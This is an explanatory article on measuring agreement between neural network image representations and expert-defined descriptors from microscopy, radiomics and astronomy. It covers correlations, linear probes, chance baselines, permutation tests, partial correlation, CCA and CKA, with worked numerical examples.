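# Agreement between neural network representations and expert-defined visual features

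## What are learned representations and expert-defined visual features?

Agreement between neural network representations and expert-defined visual features is how well two numerical descriptions of the same images predict each other. One description comes from an artificial neural network, a program that has learned from example images how to turn a picture into a list of numbers. The other comes from formulas that specialists wrote to measure specific properties, such as the average brightness of a cell or the roundness of a tumour's outline. A network's usual training does not force its numbers to correspond to the experts' measurements, so a network trained on cells could encode the size of the nucleus in a single number, spread it over fifty, or leave it out.

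### From pixels to two tables

A digital image is a grid of pixels. A grey image stores one brightness value per pixel, and a colour photograph stores three, for red, green and blue. An image network passes these values through a chain of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero, and passes the results on. In a convolutional network, the early layers apply the same small set of weights at every position, which produces a map of where a local pattern, such as an edge, occurs. Later layers combine these maps over larger areas. Vision transformers, the other common design, cut the image into patches and mix information between them at every layer.

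The weights usually start out random. Training gradually changes them so that the network gets better at a set task, called its objective, such as naming the object in a photograph or filling in hidden parts of an image.

Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write a network with $L$ layers as

$$f = f^{(L)} \circ f^{(L-1)} \circ \dots \circ f^{(1)},$$

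where the image enters on the right. Stop the chain after some layer, and the numbers at that point are the image's representation (or embedding) at that layer. Each number in the list is one unit. If the layer produces maps, researchers flatten them into one long list or average each map over its positions.

If we run $N$ images through the network and write each representation as a row, we get a table $X$ with $N$ rows and $D$ columns, in which $X_{ij}$ is the value of unit $j$ for image $i$. The order of the columns is arbitrary, so we can't infer what a unit represents from its position. Swapping two units, along with the matching weights in the next layer, doesn't change the function the network computes.

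The second table, $Y$, lists the same images in the same order, but each column is a descriptor, a quantity that software computes from the image using a human-written formula.

In practice, the tables often don't describe single images directly. Treis, Moshkov and colleagues (2026), in *Same Encoder, Different Winner*, built $X$ and $Y$ for Cell Painting, a method that stains six compartments of the cell with fluorescent dyes. Each row stood for a well, a small compartment of a laboratory plate in which all the cells receive the same treatment. The largest of the three datasets had 104,166 wells. The networks produced 128 numbers per cell, which the researchers averaged over each well and then compressed to 50, so each column of their $X$ is a weighted sum of units rather than a single unit. Their $Y$ had between 1,358 and 1,443 columns, depending on the dataset.

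### The main families of descriptors

Most descriptors of cells and tumours require a mask, which marks the pixels that belong to the object. Shape descriptors depend only on the mask, while brightness and texture descriptors also depend on the pixel values. A neural network now often produces the mask, as in the work of Treis and colleagues. People still define the formula for each descriptor, but any error in the mask's outline affects the result.

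**Brightness and contrast.** For an object with $n$ pixels of brightness $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the mean brightness and the standard deviation are

$$\bar p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-\bar p)^2}.$$

The standard deviation $s$ is the simplest measure of contrast. Neither the mean nor $s$ has a natural unit in microscopy. CellProfiler's manual page *Measurement* explains that microscopes have no absolute calibration and that the software by default divides every pixel by the largest possible value. A mean of 0.3 may therefore represent different amounts of light on different instruments.

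**Colour.** Hue and saturation are computed from a pixel's red, green and blue values ($R$, $G$, $B$). Let $M$ be the largest of the three and $m$ the smallest. Saturation is $(M-m)/M$, which is 0 for grey and 1 for a pure colour. Hue is an angle on a colour wheel. It equals $60^\circ \times (G-B)/(M-m)$ if red is the largest value, $120^\circ + 60^\circ \times (B-R)/(M-m)$ if green is the largest, and $240^\circ + 60^\circ \times (R-G)/(M-m)$ if blue is the largest. An orange pixel with values (1, 0.5, 0) has saturation 1 and hue 30°. Averaging hues can mislead, because 359° and 1° are both red but their average, 180°, is cyan. A colour histogram avoids this by counting how many pixels fall into each range of values. With 256 ranges for each of red, green and blue, it has 768 entries.

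**Size and shape.** Area is the number of pixels in the mask. Circularity, which CellProfiler lists as FormFactor, is

$$\frac{4\pi \times \text{area}}{\text{perimeter}^2}.$$

It equals 1 for a circle and about 0.79 for a square. PyRadiomics' *Radiomic Features*, the documentation of a toolkit for medical scans, defines a two-dimensional version of sphericity as $2\sqrt{\pi A}/P$, where $A$ is area and $P$ is perimeter. This is the square root of the previous measure, so a square scores 0.89.

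PyRadiomics defines elongation as $\sqrt{\lambda_{\text{minor}}/\lambda_{\text{major}}}$, where $\lambda_{\text{minor}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{major}}$ are the variances of the pixel positions along the object's short and long axes. A circle has an elongation of 1, and an ellipse twice as long as it is wide has an elongation of 0.5. Despite its name, the value falls as the object becomes longer relative to its width.

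**Zernike moments.** These describe how an object fills a circle drawn around it. The recipe is to scale the enclosing circle to radius 1, give each point its distance $\rho$ from the centre and its angle $\theta$, and measure how strongly the image $g$ overlaps with each of a fixed set of wave-like patterns:

$$A_{nm} = \frac{n+1}{\pi}\int_0^{2\pi}\!\int_0^1 g(\rho,\theta)\,R_{nm}(\rho)\,e^{-im\theta}\,\rho\,d\rho\,d\theta,$$

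$$R_{nm}(\rho)=\sum_{k=0}^{(n-m)/2}\frac{(-1)^k\,(n-k)!}{k!\,\left(\frac{n+m}{2}-k\right)!\,\left(\frac{n-m}{2}-k\right)!}\,\rho^{\,n-2k}.$$

Here $n$ is the order of the pattern, and $m$ runs from 0 to $n$ with $n-m$ even. Software replaces the integral with a sum over pixels. Rotating the object changes only the phase of $A_{nm}$, so the magnitude $|A_{nm}|$ describes the object independently of its orientation. CellProfiler uses orders up to 9, which gives 30 numbers. One module computes them from the object's mask to describe its shape, and another computes them from the brightness inside the object. For brightness, the moment with $n=m=1$ is large when one side of the cell is bright and the other dark.

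**Texture.** Shuffle the pixels inside a cell and neither the mean nor the standard deviation changes, though the picture is ruined. Texture descriptors register the difference because they depend on pairs of neighbouring pixels. The standard recipe first sorts brightness into a few grey levels and then counts $P(i,j)$, the number of times that levels $i$ and $j$ sit next to each other in a chosen direction. This table of counts is the co-occurrence matrix. Dividing by the total gives proportions $p(i,j)$, and one of the descriptors that follow from them is

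$$\text{contrast} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j}(i-j)^2\,p(i,j).$$

The PyRadiomics documentation uses a 5 × 5 example image with five grey levels. Each row has four horizontal pairs, so the image has 20 pairs, or 40 counts when each pair is counted in both directions. The fourth row, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, contains the image's only three horizontal pairs of ones, so $P(1,1)=6$. The contrast for the whole image is 116/40 = 2.9, whereas a uniform image would have a contrast of 0. (This is a different quantity from the standard deviation above, which is also called contrast.) CellProfiler derives 13 texture measurements from the matrix. Version 2 used 8 grey levels, version 3 used 256, and version 4 lets the user choose, so a texture value means little without its settings.

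### The experts' toolkits

CellProfiler is the most widely used software for measuring large numbers of cells. It repeats its measurements for every stain and for the nucleus, the cytoplasm and the whole cell, so the number of features grows quickly. *Scalable Batch Correction for Cell Painting via Batch-Dependent Kernels and Adaptive Sampling* (2026) reports about 4,762 features per well. Many are near-duplicates, and researchers usually prune the set before analysis.

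An advantage of such features is that anyone can recompute them. In *cp_measure*, Muñoz, Treis and colleagues (2025) moved CellProfiler's measurements into a programming library and compared the two tools on 300 images with identical masks. For over 95% of features, the values from one tool explained more than 90% of the variance in the other ($R^2 > 0.9$). The rest agreed less closely, so their values depend on the implementation as well as the formula. The researchers attributed the differences to edge cases that the two tools handle differently.

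The equivalent for medical scans is radiomics. In *A Review of Handcrafted and Deep Radiomics in Neurological Diseases*, Lavrova, Khan and colleagues (2024) divide radiomic features into shape, intensity and texture. They note that radiomics developed in cancer research because clinicians there already outline tumours to plan treatment. The software PyRadiomics extracts about 1,500 features per image on average, of which only 16 describe shape. The total is high because the software recalculates intensity and texture features on filtered copies of the scan.

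Astronomers use far fewer features. Conselice (2003), in *The Relationship Between Stellar Light Distributions of Galaxies and their Formation Histories*, argued from 240 images that concentration, asymmetry and clumpiness are enough to separate the major classes of galaxy. Holzschuh, O'Riordan and colleagues (2022), in *Realistic galaxy images and improved robustness in machine learning tasks*, define concentration as $5\log_{10}(r_{80}/r_{20})$, where the two radii enclose 80% and 20% of the galaxy's light. According to *Observations of the Initial Formation and Evolution of Spiral galaxies* (2022), values run from roughly 2 to 5, disc galaxies lie between 3 and 4, and most systems above 4 are ellipticals. To measure asymmetry, software rotates the image by 180° about the galaxy's centre, subtracts the result from the original, sums the absolute differences, divides by the total light and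 corrects for the background.

"Expert-defined" excludes class labels and human similarity ratings, although researchers also compare both with networks. Class labels such as "dog" or "malignant" are excluded, even if a specialist assigned them, because no written formula leads from the pixels to the label. Similarity ratings are volunteers' judgments of how alike two pictures look. Expert-defined features can still be hard to interpret. Roundness is easy to picture, but the magnitude of the seventh-order Zernike moment is not, and Serrano, Peters and colleagues (2025) point out in *Progress and new challenges in image-based profiling* that a clear mathematical definition does not always translate into biological meaning.

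### Why researchers compare the tables

Researchers most often compare learned representations with expert-defined features to name what a network's units represent. Serrano and colleagues describe learned features as "anonymous latent variables", and a biologist learns little from knowing that unit 212 changed after a drug treatment. With named features, researchers can describe what changed. Muñoz and colleagues trained a classifier on descriptors of the nuclei of astrocytes, which are support cells in the brain, and it predicted the day of the cells' development with 87% accuracy. The most informative descriptor was the length of the nucleus's short axis, so the researchers could say that nuclei widen as the cells mature.

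Comparison can also expose shortcuts, which are patterns that give the right answer in a particular dataset for the wrong reason. Treis and colleagues trained some networks on crops around single cells and others on the same crops with everything outside the cell blacked out. They then scored each network on grouping wells that had received the same treatment. On one dataset, RxRx1, the networks restricted to the cell scored only 33% to 51% as high as the others. Much of the apparent ability to recognise treatments had come from neighbouring cells and background. This extra signal did not consistently help to predict the descriptors of the cell itself, so the comparison with $Y$ helped to locate the signal outside the cell.

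A more ambitious hope is that networks capture something the experts missed. Serrano and colleagues cite a test of matching images by how a drug acts, in which a network called CLOOME placed a correct match in its top ten 61.3% of the time, against 24.5% for CellProfiler features. In another comparison, the two approaches performed equally well. Where a network performs better, its representation must contain usable information that the expert-defined features lack or express badly. The advantage could come from new biology or from better suppression of technical differences between experiments, and the score alone cannot show which.

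### Training variants and three different claims

All of this would be simpler if there were one network to explain. In practice a laboratory can train many versions that do the task about equally well, and each gives its own $X$ for the same images. Such training variants differ in one or more of five respects:

- the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training images;
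- the architecture, meaning the type, number and width of the layers;
- the objective, for example predicting labels or reconstructing hidden patches;
- the training data;
- the augmentation, meaning the changes (crops, rotations, altered colours) that the researcher makes to training images while asking for the same output.

Published comparisons often vary several factors at once. Treis and colleagues compared three networks that differed in both pretraining data and design, so a gap between them can't be attributed to either factor alone.

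The sentence "the network has learned nuclear area" can mean three things. The weakest meaning is that area is readable, which means a researcher can fit a rule that predicts the area column of $Y$ from $X$ and still works on images not used to fit it. The usual rule is a weighted sum of units, called a linear probe.

A stronger claim is that area is stably readable, meaning that the same procedure succeeds in every variant, though the probe's weights may differ because the units have no fixed order. One training run cannot establish this. Treis and colleagues trained each configuration only once, and they say that repeating the training with several seeds would strengthen confidence in their smaller effects.

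The last claim is that the network uses area, meaning that its output would change if someone altered only the information about area in its representation. Even stable readability does not establish this. Area may be readable only because large nuclei in that dataset also happen to be dim, while the output depends on brightness. A network could also use roundness in a form that no weighted sum of its units recovers, so failing to read out a feature does not show that the network does not use it.

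## How is agreement with a single feature measured?

The simplest way to compare a representation with an expert-defined feature is to correlate one unit's activations with the feature's values across images. Other measures take the best match among all the units, or predict the feature from a combination of units. The same network can score badly on one of these measures and perfectly on another.

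### Correlating one unit with one descriptor

Let $x_i$ be the value of a unit for image $i$, and let $y_i$ be the value of a descriptor, such as nuclear area, for the same image. Over $N$ images with means $\bar x$ and $\bar y$, the Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-\bar y)^2}}.$$

The Pearson correlation $r$ between a unit's activation and a descriptor runs from −1 to 1, and reaches either end only if the points lie exactly on a straight line. Its square is the share of the descriptor's variance that a straight line accounts for, so a correlation of 0.5 leaves three quarters of the variance unexplained. Adding a constant to the unit's activation, or multiplying it by a positive number, doesn't change $r$, which is convenient because units have no natural scale.

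Pearson correlation understates relationships that are consistent but curved. Suppose five nuclei have areas of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a unit takes the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The unit puts the nuclei in exactly the right order, but $r$ is only 0.93. A single extreme image, such as one with a bright speck of dust, can also shift $r$ a lot. Spearman correlation reduces both problems by replacing each value with its rank before applying the formula above. If there are no ties, this simplifies to

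$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of image $i$. For the five nuclei, $\rho = 1$.

Neither measure detects a relationship that rises and then falls. If the unit's values were 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0, both correlations would be zero, even though the unit would respond most to medium-sized nuclei and so carry information about area. Hue causes a related problem because it is an angle. Replacing it with two descriptors, its sine and cosine, avoids this.

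Prinzi, Militello and colleagues (2024), in *Rad4XCNN*, used Spearman correlation to name the units of networks that classify breast lesions on ultrasound. They correlated the units with 474 radiomic features and kept every pair above a threshold, which they varied from 0.30 to 0.45. In ResNet50, a convolutional network, the features with the most matches were energy (the sum of the squared pixel values) and the closely related total energy, with 15 matches at the lowest threshold and 2 at the highest. They found no matches in a vision transformer.

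The rule keeps only positive correlations, so it discards a unit whose activation falls steadily as energy rises, although such a unit is just as informative. The transformer result shows only that no single unit tracked a radiomic feature closely; several units together might have done so.

### The best-matching unit

A common summary of unit-by-unit correlations is the score of the best unit. For descriptor $k$, the researcher first finds

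$$j^* = \arg\max_j \left|\,r(X_j, Y_k)\right|$$

on one set of images, where $X_j$ is the column for unit $j$ and $Y_k$ is the column for the descriptor. The absolute value ensures that strong negative correlations count. The score is then the correlation between unit $j^*$ and the descriptor on a second set of images.

This score can be low even when the representation contains the descriptor exactly. Let $b$ be brightness and $n$ an unrelated factor, such as the orientation of the cell, and suppose that they are independent and each have variance 1. A network has two units,

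$$u_1 = \frac{b+n}{\sqrt2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{b-n}{\sqrt2}.$$

Each unit has variance 1 and a correlation of $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$ with brightness, so the best unit accounts for half the variance in brightness. But $(u_1+u_2)/\sqrt2 = b$, so the two units together recover brightness exactly. A second network whose units were $b$ and $n$ would hold the same information but score 1.

The two networks differ only by a change of axes. If we plot each image as a point, with one axis per unit, rotating (and, here, mirroring) one network's points gives the other's without changing the distances between images. A single unit's correlation with a feature falls as the feature is spread evenly over more units. If brightness contributes equally to 50 units and independent factors fill the rest of the space, each unit correlates only $1/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.14$ with brightness.

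How much this matters depends on whether training tends to align features with individual units. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) tested this on AlexNet, an early convolutional network. The researchers counted how many human-labelled concepts, such as objects and textures, had a matching unit among the 256 units of its fifth convolutional layer. They then applied a random rotation, which replaced each unit with a weighted sum of all 256, and the number of matched concepts fell by 80%.

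The rotation barely changed how accurately the network could classify scenes. After the researchers retrained the later layers on each representation, the network classified 51.9% of scenes correctly with the original and 51.7% with the rotated one. The task therefore didn't require the layer's units to line up with human concepts, yet they did so far better than random directions.

This doesn't hold for every layer. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) repeated the rotation test on newer networks, modified so that no activation function followed the tested layer. The units were no easier to interpret than rotated ones, and in one type of layer rotation increased the number of interpretable units. An activation function that sets negative values to zero acts on each unit separately, which makes the units' axes different from other directions.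 Without it, the next layer's weights can undo any rotation.

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, compared the original axes of 12 language models with randomly rotated axes and with the best axes they could find for each target. When they matched units between models, the average correlation was 0.27 for the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was small but appeared in all 12 pairs of models. The original axes still fell well short of the best ones.

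The best-unit score therefore answers a narrow question: does one unit track the descriptor? A low score says little about whether the descriptor is readable from the whole representation. (Measures that compare whole tables, such as CCA, CKA and RSA with Euclidean distances, give the same result after a rotation.)

### Linear probes

A linear probe removes the dependence on axes by using all the units at once. It predicts the descriptor with a weighted sum,

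$$\hat y_i = c + \sum_{j=1}^{D} w_j x_{ij},$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the value of unit $j$ for image $i$. The network's own weights stay fixed, and only the constant $c$ and the probe's weights $w_j$ are fitted. In the example above, $w_1 = w_2 = 1/\sqrt2$ gives a perfect prediction. According to *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 to follow how well a simple linear rule could separate classes of images at successive layers of a convolutional network.

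With many units and few images, ordinary regression has too much freedom. If a network has 2,048 units and we have 100 images, some set of weights will almost always fit the descriptor perfectly, whatever the descriptor is. Ridge regression limits this by adding a penalty for large weights. It minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-\hat y_i)^2 + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{D} w_j^2,$$

and after subtracting the mean from every column, the solution is $w = (X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. A larger $\lambda$ pulls the weights closer to zero. Units should first have the same variance, because otherwise the penalty falls most heavily on units that happen to have small values.

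A given $\lambda$ has less effect when there are more images. If the units are uncorrelated and have variance 1, ridge regression multiplies each ordinary regression weight by $N/(N+\lambda)$, where $N$ is the number of images. With 100 images and $\lambda = 100$, it halves the weights, but with 10,000 images and $\lambda = 1$, it shrinks them by only 0.01%. Treis and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ with far more wells than weights, so their penalty probably had little effect, and they had little need for one.

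The usual score for a probe is the coefficient of determination on images that played no part in the fitting,

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2},$$

where $\bar y$ is the mean over those held-out images. A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting $\bar y$ for every image scores 0. Worse predictions give negative values.

Some researchers instead report the Pearson correlation between $\hat y$ and $y$, which can differ sharply from $R^2$. If a new microscope shifts otherwise perfect predictions of brightness upwards by 0.1, and the true values have a standard deviation of 0.05, the correlation is still 1 but $R^2$ is $1 - 0.1^2/0.05^2 = -3$. Treis and colleagues tested their probes on an entire batch of wells left out of the fitting, and reported the median correlation across descriptors, partly because correlation is unaffected by such offsets. This is reasonable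 for ranking wells within a batch, but would be misleading for someone who wanted to know the actual brightness.

$R^2$ also depends on how much the descriptor varies in the chosen images. If a probe measures an angle with a root-mean-square error of 6°, $R^2$ is 0.91 when the angles in the dataset have a standard deviation of 20°, but only 0.27 when the standard deviation is 7°. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026), which used probes to read continuous measurements such as hand-joint angles from frozen networks, reports that probes struggled with targets that varied little. Giving the error in the descriptor's own units alongside $R^2$ is therefore useful, especially when comparing descriptors.

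A probe can score low even when the network represents the feature, for example because the relationship between them is not linear. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) describes linear classifiers that learned to recognise categories of texture in photographs but failed on synthetic images generated from the same photographs. A nonlinear measure did detect a relationship between the two sets of images.

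The researcher may also have discarded the information before fitting the probe. For example, averaging a layer's output over image positions removes most information about where things are. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) uses averaged features from 14 image networks and cautions that a low score in this set-up doesn't show that the information is absent.

A more flexible probe, such as a small neural network, could detect nonlinear relationships, but a sufficiently flexible probe can compute the descriptor itself. Given enough training images, it could learn to measure area directly from the pixels, and its success would then be little evidence about the representation. Linear probes are a compromise, but even they can compute some descriptors themselves. Mean brightness, for example, is a weighted sum of pixel values, so a linear probe on the raw image recovers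 it exactly.

The weights of a probe also define a direction in the representation. The regression concept vector method uses this direction to test whether the network's output depends on the descriptor.

### Scores that arise by chance

The rotation example shows how a unit-wise score can be too low. It can also be too high, because the best of many meaningless correlations may look impressive. Take 100 images and a "network" whose 2,048 units are pure random noise. *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) gives the distribution we need: for independent, normally distributed variables, $r^2$ follows a beta distribution with parameters $1/2$ and $(N-2)/2$. With $N=100$, the probability that a given unit reaches a correlation of at least 0.35 in either direction is about 0.00036. The probability that at least one of the 2,048 units does so is

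$$1-(1-0.00036)^{2048} \approx 0.52.$$

We should therefore expect a best-unit correlation of about 0.35 even from a representation that contains no information about the feature. About 100 of its units would also pass a significance test at the 5% level. Chance correlations shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of images, so with 10,000 images the best of these units would typically reach only 0.036.

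Fan, Han and Liu (2013), in *Challenges of Big Data Analysis*, simulated chance correlations with 60 observations. The largest correlation was higher with 6,400 variables than with 800, and it rose further when they allowed combinations of four variables. A probe combines many more than four, and if we fit one without a penalty to 100 images, using 50 units that contain only noise, its expected $R^2$ on those same images is $50/99 \approx 0.51$.

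The standard remedy is to choose the unit, or fit the probe, on one set of images and compute the score on a second, held-out set. A noise unit that reached 0.35 on the first set has an expected correlation of zero on the second. Any other choice based on scores, such as which layer to report or how large to make $\lambda$, should also be made on the first set.

The split between training and test images must account for how the images were collected. Two photographs of the same object, or two scans of the same patient, share many properties, so a probe can do well by recognising the object. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* therefore keeps all images of an object on the same side of each split. Leaving out a whole batch, as Treis and colleagues did, is a stricter test because lighting and staining also change.

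**Permutation tests.** Even on held-out images, a score varies by chance, so we need to know how large it could be if there were no relationship. A permutation test shuffles the descriptor's values among the images and repeats the entire analysis, including the search for the best unit. If $T$ is the real score and $T_1,\dots,T_B$ are the scores from $B$ shuffles, then

$$p = \frac{1+\#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B+1},$$

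where $\#$ stands for the number of shuffles that satisfy the condition. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains that adding 1 to the top and bottom keeps the rate of false positives at or below the chosen level. It also means that 20 shuffles cannot give a $p$-value below 0.048, and 100 cannot give one below 0.0099. Shuffling leaves the representation intact, so the test automatically allows for correlations between units, which the calculation for pure noise ignored.

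Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, show why such a threshold is useful. They searched 22,528 features derived from one layer of a network that simulates fluids, looking for the one that best tracked enstrophy, a measure of how much a fluid swirls. The best had a Spearman correlation of 0.85, far above the threshold of 0.30 that they obtained from 100 shuffles. For a second target, the best correlation was 0.50, only slightly above the threshold of 0.48.

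About 10% of all features exceeded the threshold for enstrophy, so exceeding it didn't make a feature special. One likely reason is that enstrophy changes smoothly over time, and any two smoothly changing quantities tend to correlate. Shuffling the time steps destroys this smoothness and makes the threshold too easy to exceed. The same problem occurs when images come in groups, such as plates or patients, and the shuffle ignores the groups.

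Prinzi and colleagues describe no chance baseline for their ultrasound study, which makes their lowest threshold, 0.30, hard to interpret. With all 237 lesions in their main hospital dataset, fewer than one in 500,000 pairs of unrelated variables would exceed it. With only the 47 lesions they set aside for testing, about one in 50 would.

**Untrained networks.** A feature can pass both tests even if training played no part. For example, doubling the brightness of every pixel doubles every unit's value in a convolutional network that has random weights, no constant terms, no normalisation, and an activation function that sets negative values to zero. Overall brightness is therefore likely to be readable from such a network before it has learned anything. Repeating the analysis on networks with the same architecture and random weights shows how much the trained network improves on them.

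*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compared BERT, a trained language model, with 100 copies that had random weights. Linear probes on the trained model predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative better than chance at every layer. But the results at each layer were not statistically distinguishable from those at the same layer in the random copies.

In a second experiment, the researchers used ridge regression to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. When they kept a model's trained word vectors but randomised the layers above them, the last layer still gave an $R^2$ of about 0.38. The trained layers did significantly better by the end of the network, but comparing them only with zero would have overstated their contribution.

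If an untrained network also scores high, the feature is still readable, but that result undermines the often more interesting claim that the network learned the feature.

### Separating correlated descriptors

Descriptors are rarely independent of each other, so a unit that follows brightness may correlate with size as well. Partial correlation estimates how much of the relationship remains after we allow for a second descriptor. For a score $u$ (a unit's value or a probe's prediction), size $s$ and brightness $b$, it is

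$$r_{us\cdot b} = \frac{r_{us}-r_{ub}\,r_{sb}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ub}^2)(1-r_{sb}^2)}}.$$

Suppose that the score correlates 0.6 with size and 0.8 with brightness, and that size and brightness correlate 0.75 with each other. The partial correlation with size after allowing for brightness is zero, because its numerator is $0.6-0.8\times0.75 = 0$. A score that responded only to brightness would show the same correlation of 0.6 with size. The partial correlation with brightness after allowing for size is $0.35/\sqrt{0.64\times0.4375} \approx 0.66$.

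To control for several descriptors at once, we can use linear regression to predict both the score and the size from them, and then correlate the residuals.

In the ultrasound study by Prinzi and colleagues, only five radiomic features, in their original or filtered versions, accounted for all the matches: energy, total energy and three measures of non-uniformity. All five tend to increase with the number of pixels in the lesion. The network could also have detected size, because the researchers shrank large image patches to 128 × 128 pixels but padded smaller ones with zeros, which left a blank border. The matched units may therefore track the lesion's size rather than its texture or brightness. Partial correlations controlling for lesion area would test this.

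A partial correlation of zero applies only to the score tested, and another weighted sum of the same units might still recover size. In the example above, 44% of the variance in size is unrelated to brightness ($1-0.75^2 \approx 0.44$), and we can fit a new probe to predict only that part. If the probe succeeds on held-out images, the representation contains information about size beyond what brightness provides.

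Partial correlation removes only linear relationships, so a curved link between size and brightness can leave a misleading correlation. Errors in measuring brightness have a similar effect, which researchers can correct if they know how reliable the measurement is. If two descriptors correlate at 0.99, only 2% of the variance in one is independent of the other, and much of that may be noise. In that case, researchers can't determine from the images which descriptor the score follows.

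A cleaner solution is to create images in which the properties vary independently. Aubry and Russell (2015), in *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery*, rendered three-dimensional models and simple shapes in every combination of the properties they wanted to study. For each value of a property $k$, such as position, they averaged the representation over all settings of the other properties. They called the result $F_k$ and computed

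$$R_k = \frac{\operatorname{var}(F_k)}{\operatorname{var}(F)},$$

where $F$ is the full representation and the variance is summed over units. Because the properties are uncorrelated by design, these shares and a remainder for interactions add up to 1. In one test, the researchers placed a black rectangle at 36 positions with 12 different aspect ratios. In AlexNet's second-to-last layer, position accounted for 33.9% of the variance and aspect ratio for 37.0%, leaving 29.1% that depended on the combination.

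This share is the proportion of the representation's variance that the property explains, whereas a probe's $R^2$ is the proportion of the property's variance that the representation explains. A probe could still predict a property with a share of 1% perfectly if the property's effect lay in a direction that nothing else influenced. Artificial images also have a drawback, since a network trained on photographs may respond differently to a black rectangle than to photographed objects.

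## How are whole sets of features compared?

A linear probe handles one descriptor at a time, so a table of 1,400 descriptors produces 1,400 scores. Other measures compare the whole representation $X$ with the whole descriptor table $Y$ and return a single number. Most of them became popular for comparing two networks, or a network and a brain, but they work for any two tables whose rows describe the same images. Four common measures are canonical correlation analysis (CCA), centred kernel alignment (CKA), representational similarity analysis (RSA) and the orthogonal Procrustes distance. They differ mainly in how much weight they give to features that vary little within the representation.

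Principal components make this difference easy to see. After we subtract each column's mean, the first principal component of a table is the direction along which the images vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest variation among those uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Let $u_i$ be the list of the images' values on component $i$ of $X$, scaled to length 1, and let $\lambda_i$ be the component's variance before scaling. Let $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ be the same quantities for component $j$ of $Y$. Then $(u_i\cdot v_j)^2$ is the squared correlation between component $i$ of the representation and component $j$ of the descriptor table.

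### Canonical correlation analysis

CCA finds a weighted sum of units and a weighted sum of descriptors that correlate with each other as strongly as possible. Their correlation is $\rho_1$. It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, and continues until it has used up the $p$ columns of the narrower table. A common summary is the mean squared correlation, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, write in terms of components as

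$$R^2_{\text{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i^2 = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}(u_i\cdot v_j)^2.$$

With a single descriptor, this is the $R^2$ of an ordinary linear probe without a penalty, measured on the images used to fit it.

The variances $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ don't appear in the formula, so a component counts equally whether it varies a lot or a little. More generally, the score stays the same under any invertible linear map, which replaces the columns with weighted sums from which we could recover the originals. Converting areas from pixels to square micrometres is one such map. This is convenient for descriptor tables, which mix brightness, lengths and angles.

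Equal weighting can make the score misleadingly low when descriptors are nearly redundant. If two texture measurements correlate at 0.99, the small difference between them forms its own component, and CCA gives it as much weight as their average. If that difference is mostly noise, the score falls even when the network captures everything meaningful in both measurements.

Two variants are designed to reduce the influence of such components. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) discards the smallest principal components of each table, usually keeping enough to account for 99% of the variance, and then applies CCA. The descriptors' units affect which components it discards, so researchers should first rescale every descriptor to variance 1.

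Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the correlations but replaces their plain average with

$$\rho_{\text{PW}} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j |h_i\cdot x_j|,$$

where $h_i$ is the $i$-th weighted sum that CCA found in $X$ and $x_j$ is column $j$ of $X$. A correlation therefore counts for more if its weighted sum accounts for more of the representation. The weights come from only one of the tables, so swapping $X$ and $Y$ can change the score. Rotating $X$ can change it too, because the absolute values depend on the axes.

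### Centred kernel alignment

CKA compares relationships between images. The table $XX^\top$ has one row and one column per image, and each entry is the dot product of two images' representations. It is large and positive when both images differ from the average in the same direction. $YY^\top$ does the same for the descriptors. Linear CKA measures how closely these two tables match:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F} = \frac{\sum_i\sum_j \lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(u_i\cdot v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}},$$

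where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a table's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Other versions replace the dot product with a nonlinear measure of similarity, but Kornblith and colleagues found that this made little difference in most of their experiments.

The second form of the equation contains the same squared correlations as CCA, but now multiplied by the variances. Suppose that a representation has two components, brightness with variance 10 and the length of the nucleus with variance 1. If $Y$ contains a single descriptor that lies exactly on component $k$, only one squared correlation is nonzero, and the formula reduces to

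$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lambda_k}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}}.$$

The CKA with the representation is $10/\sqrt{101}\approx0.995$ for brightness and $1/\sqrt{101}\approx0.10$ for length. A linear probe would recover both perfectly, and CCA would give both a score of 1. A low CKA therefore doesn't show that a descriptor is missing from the representation.

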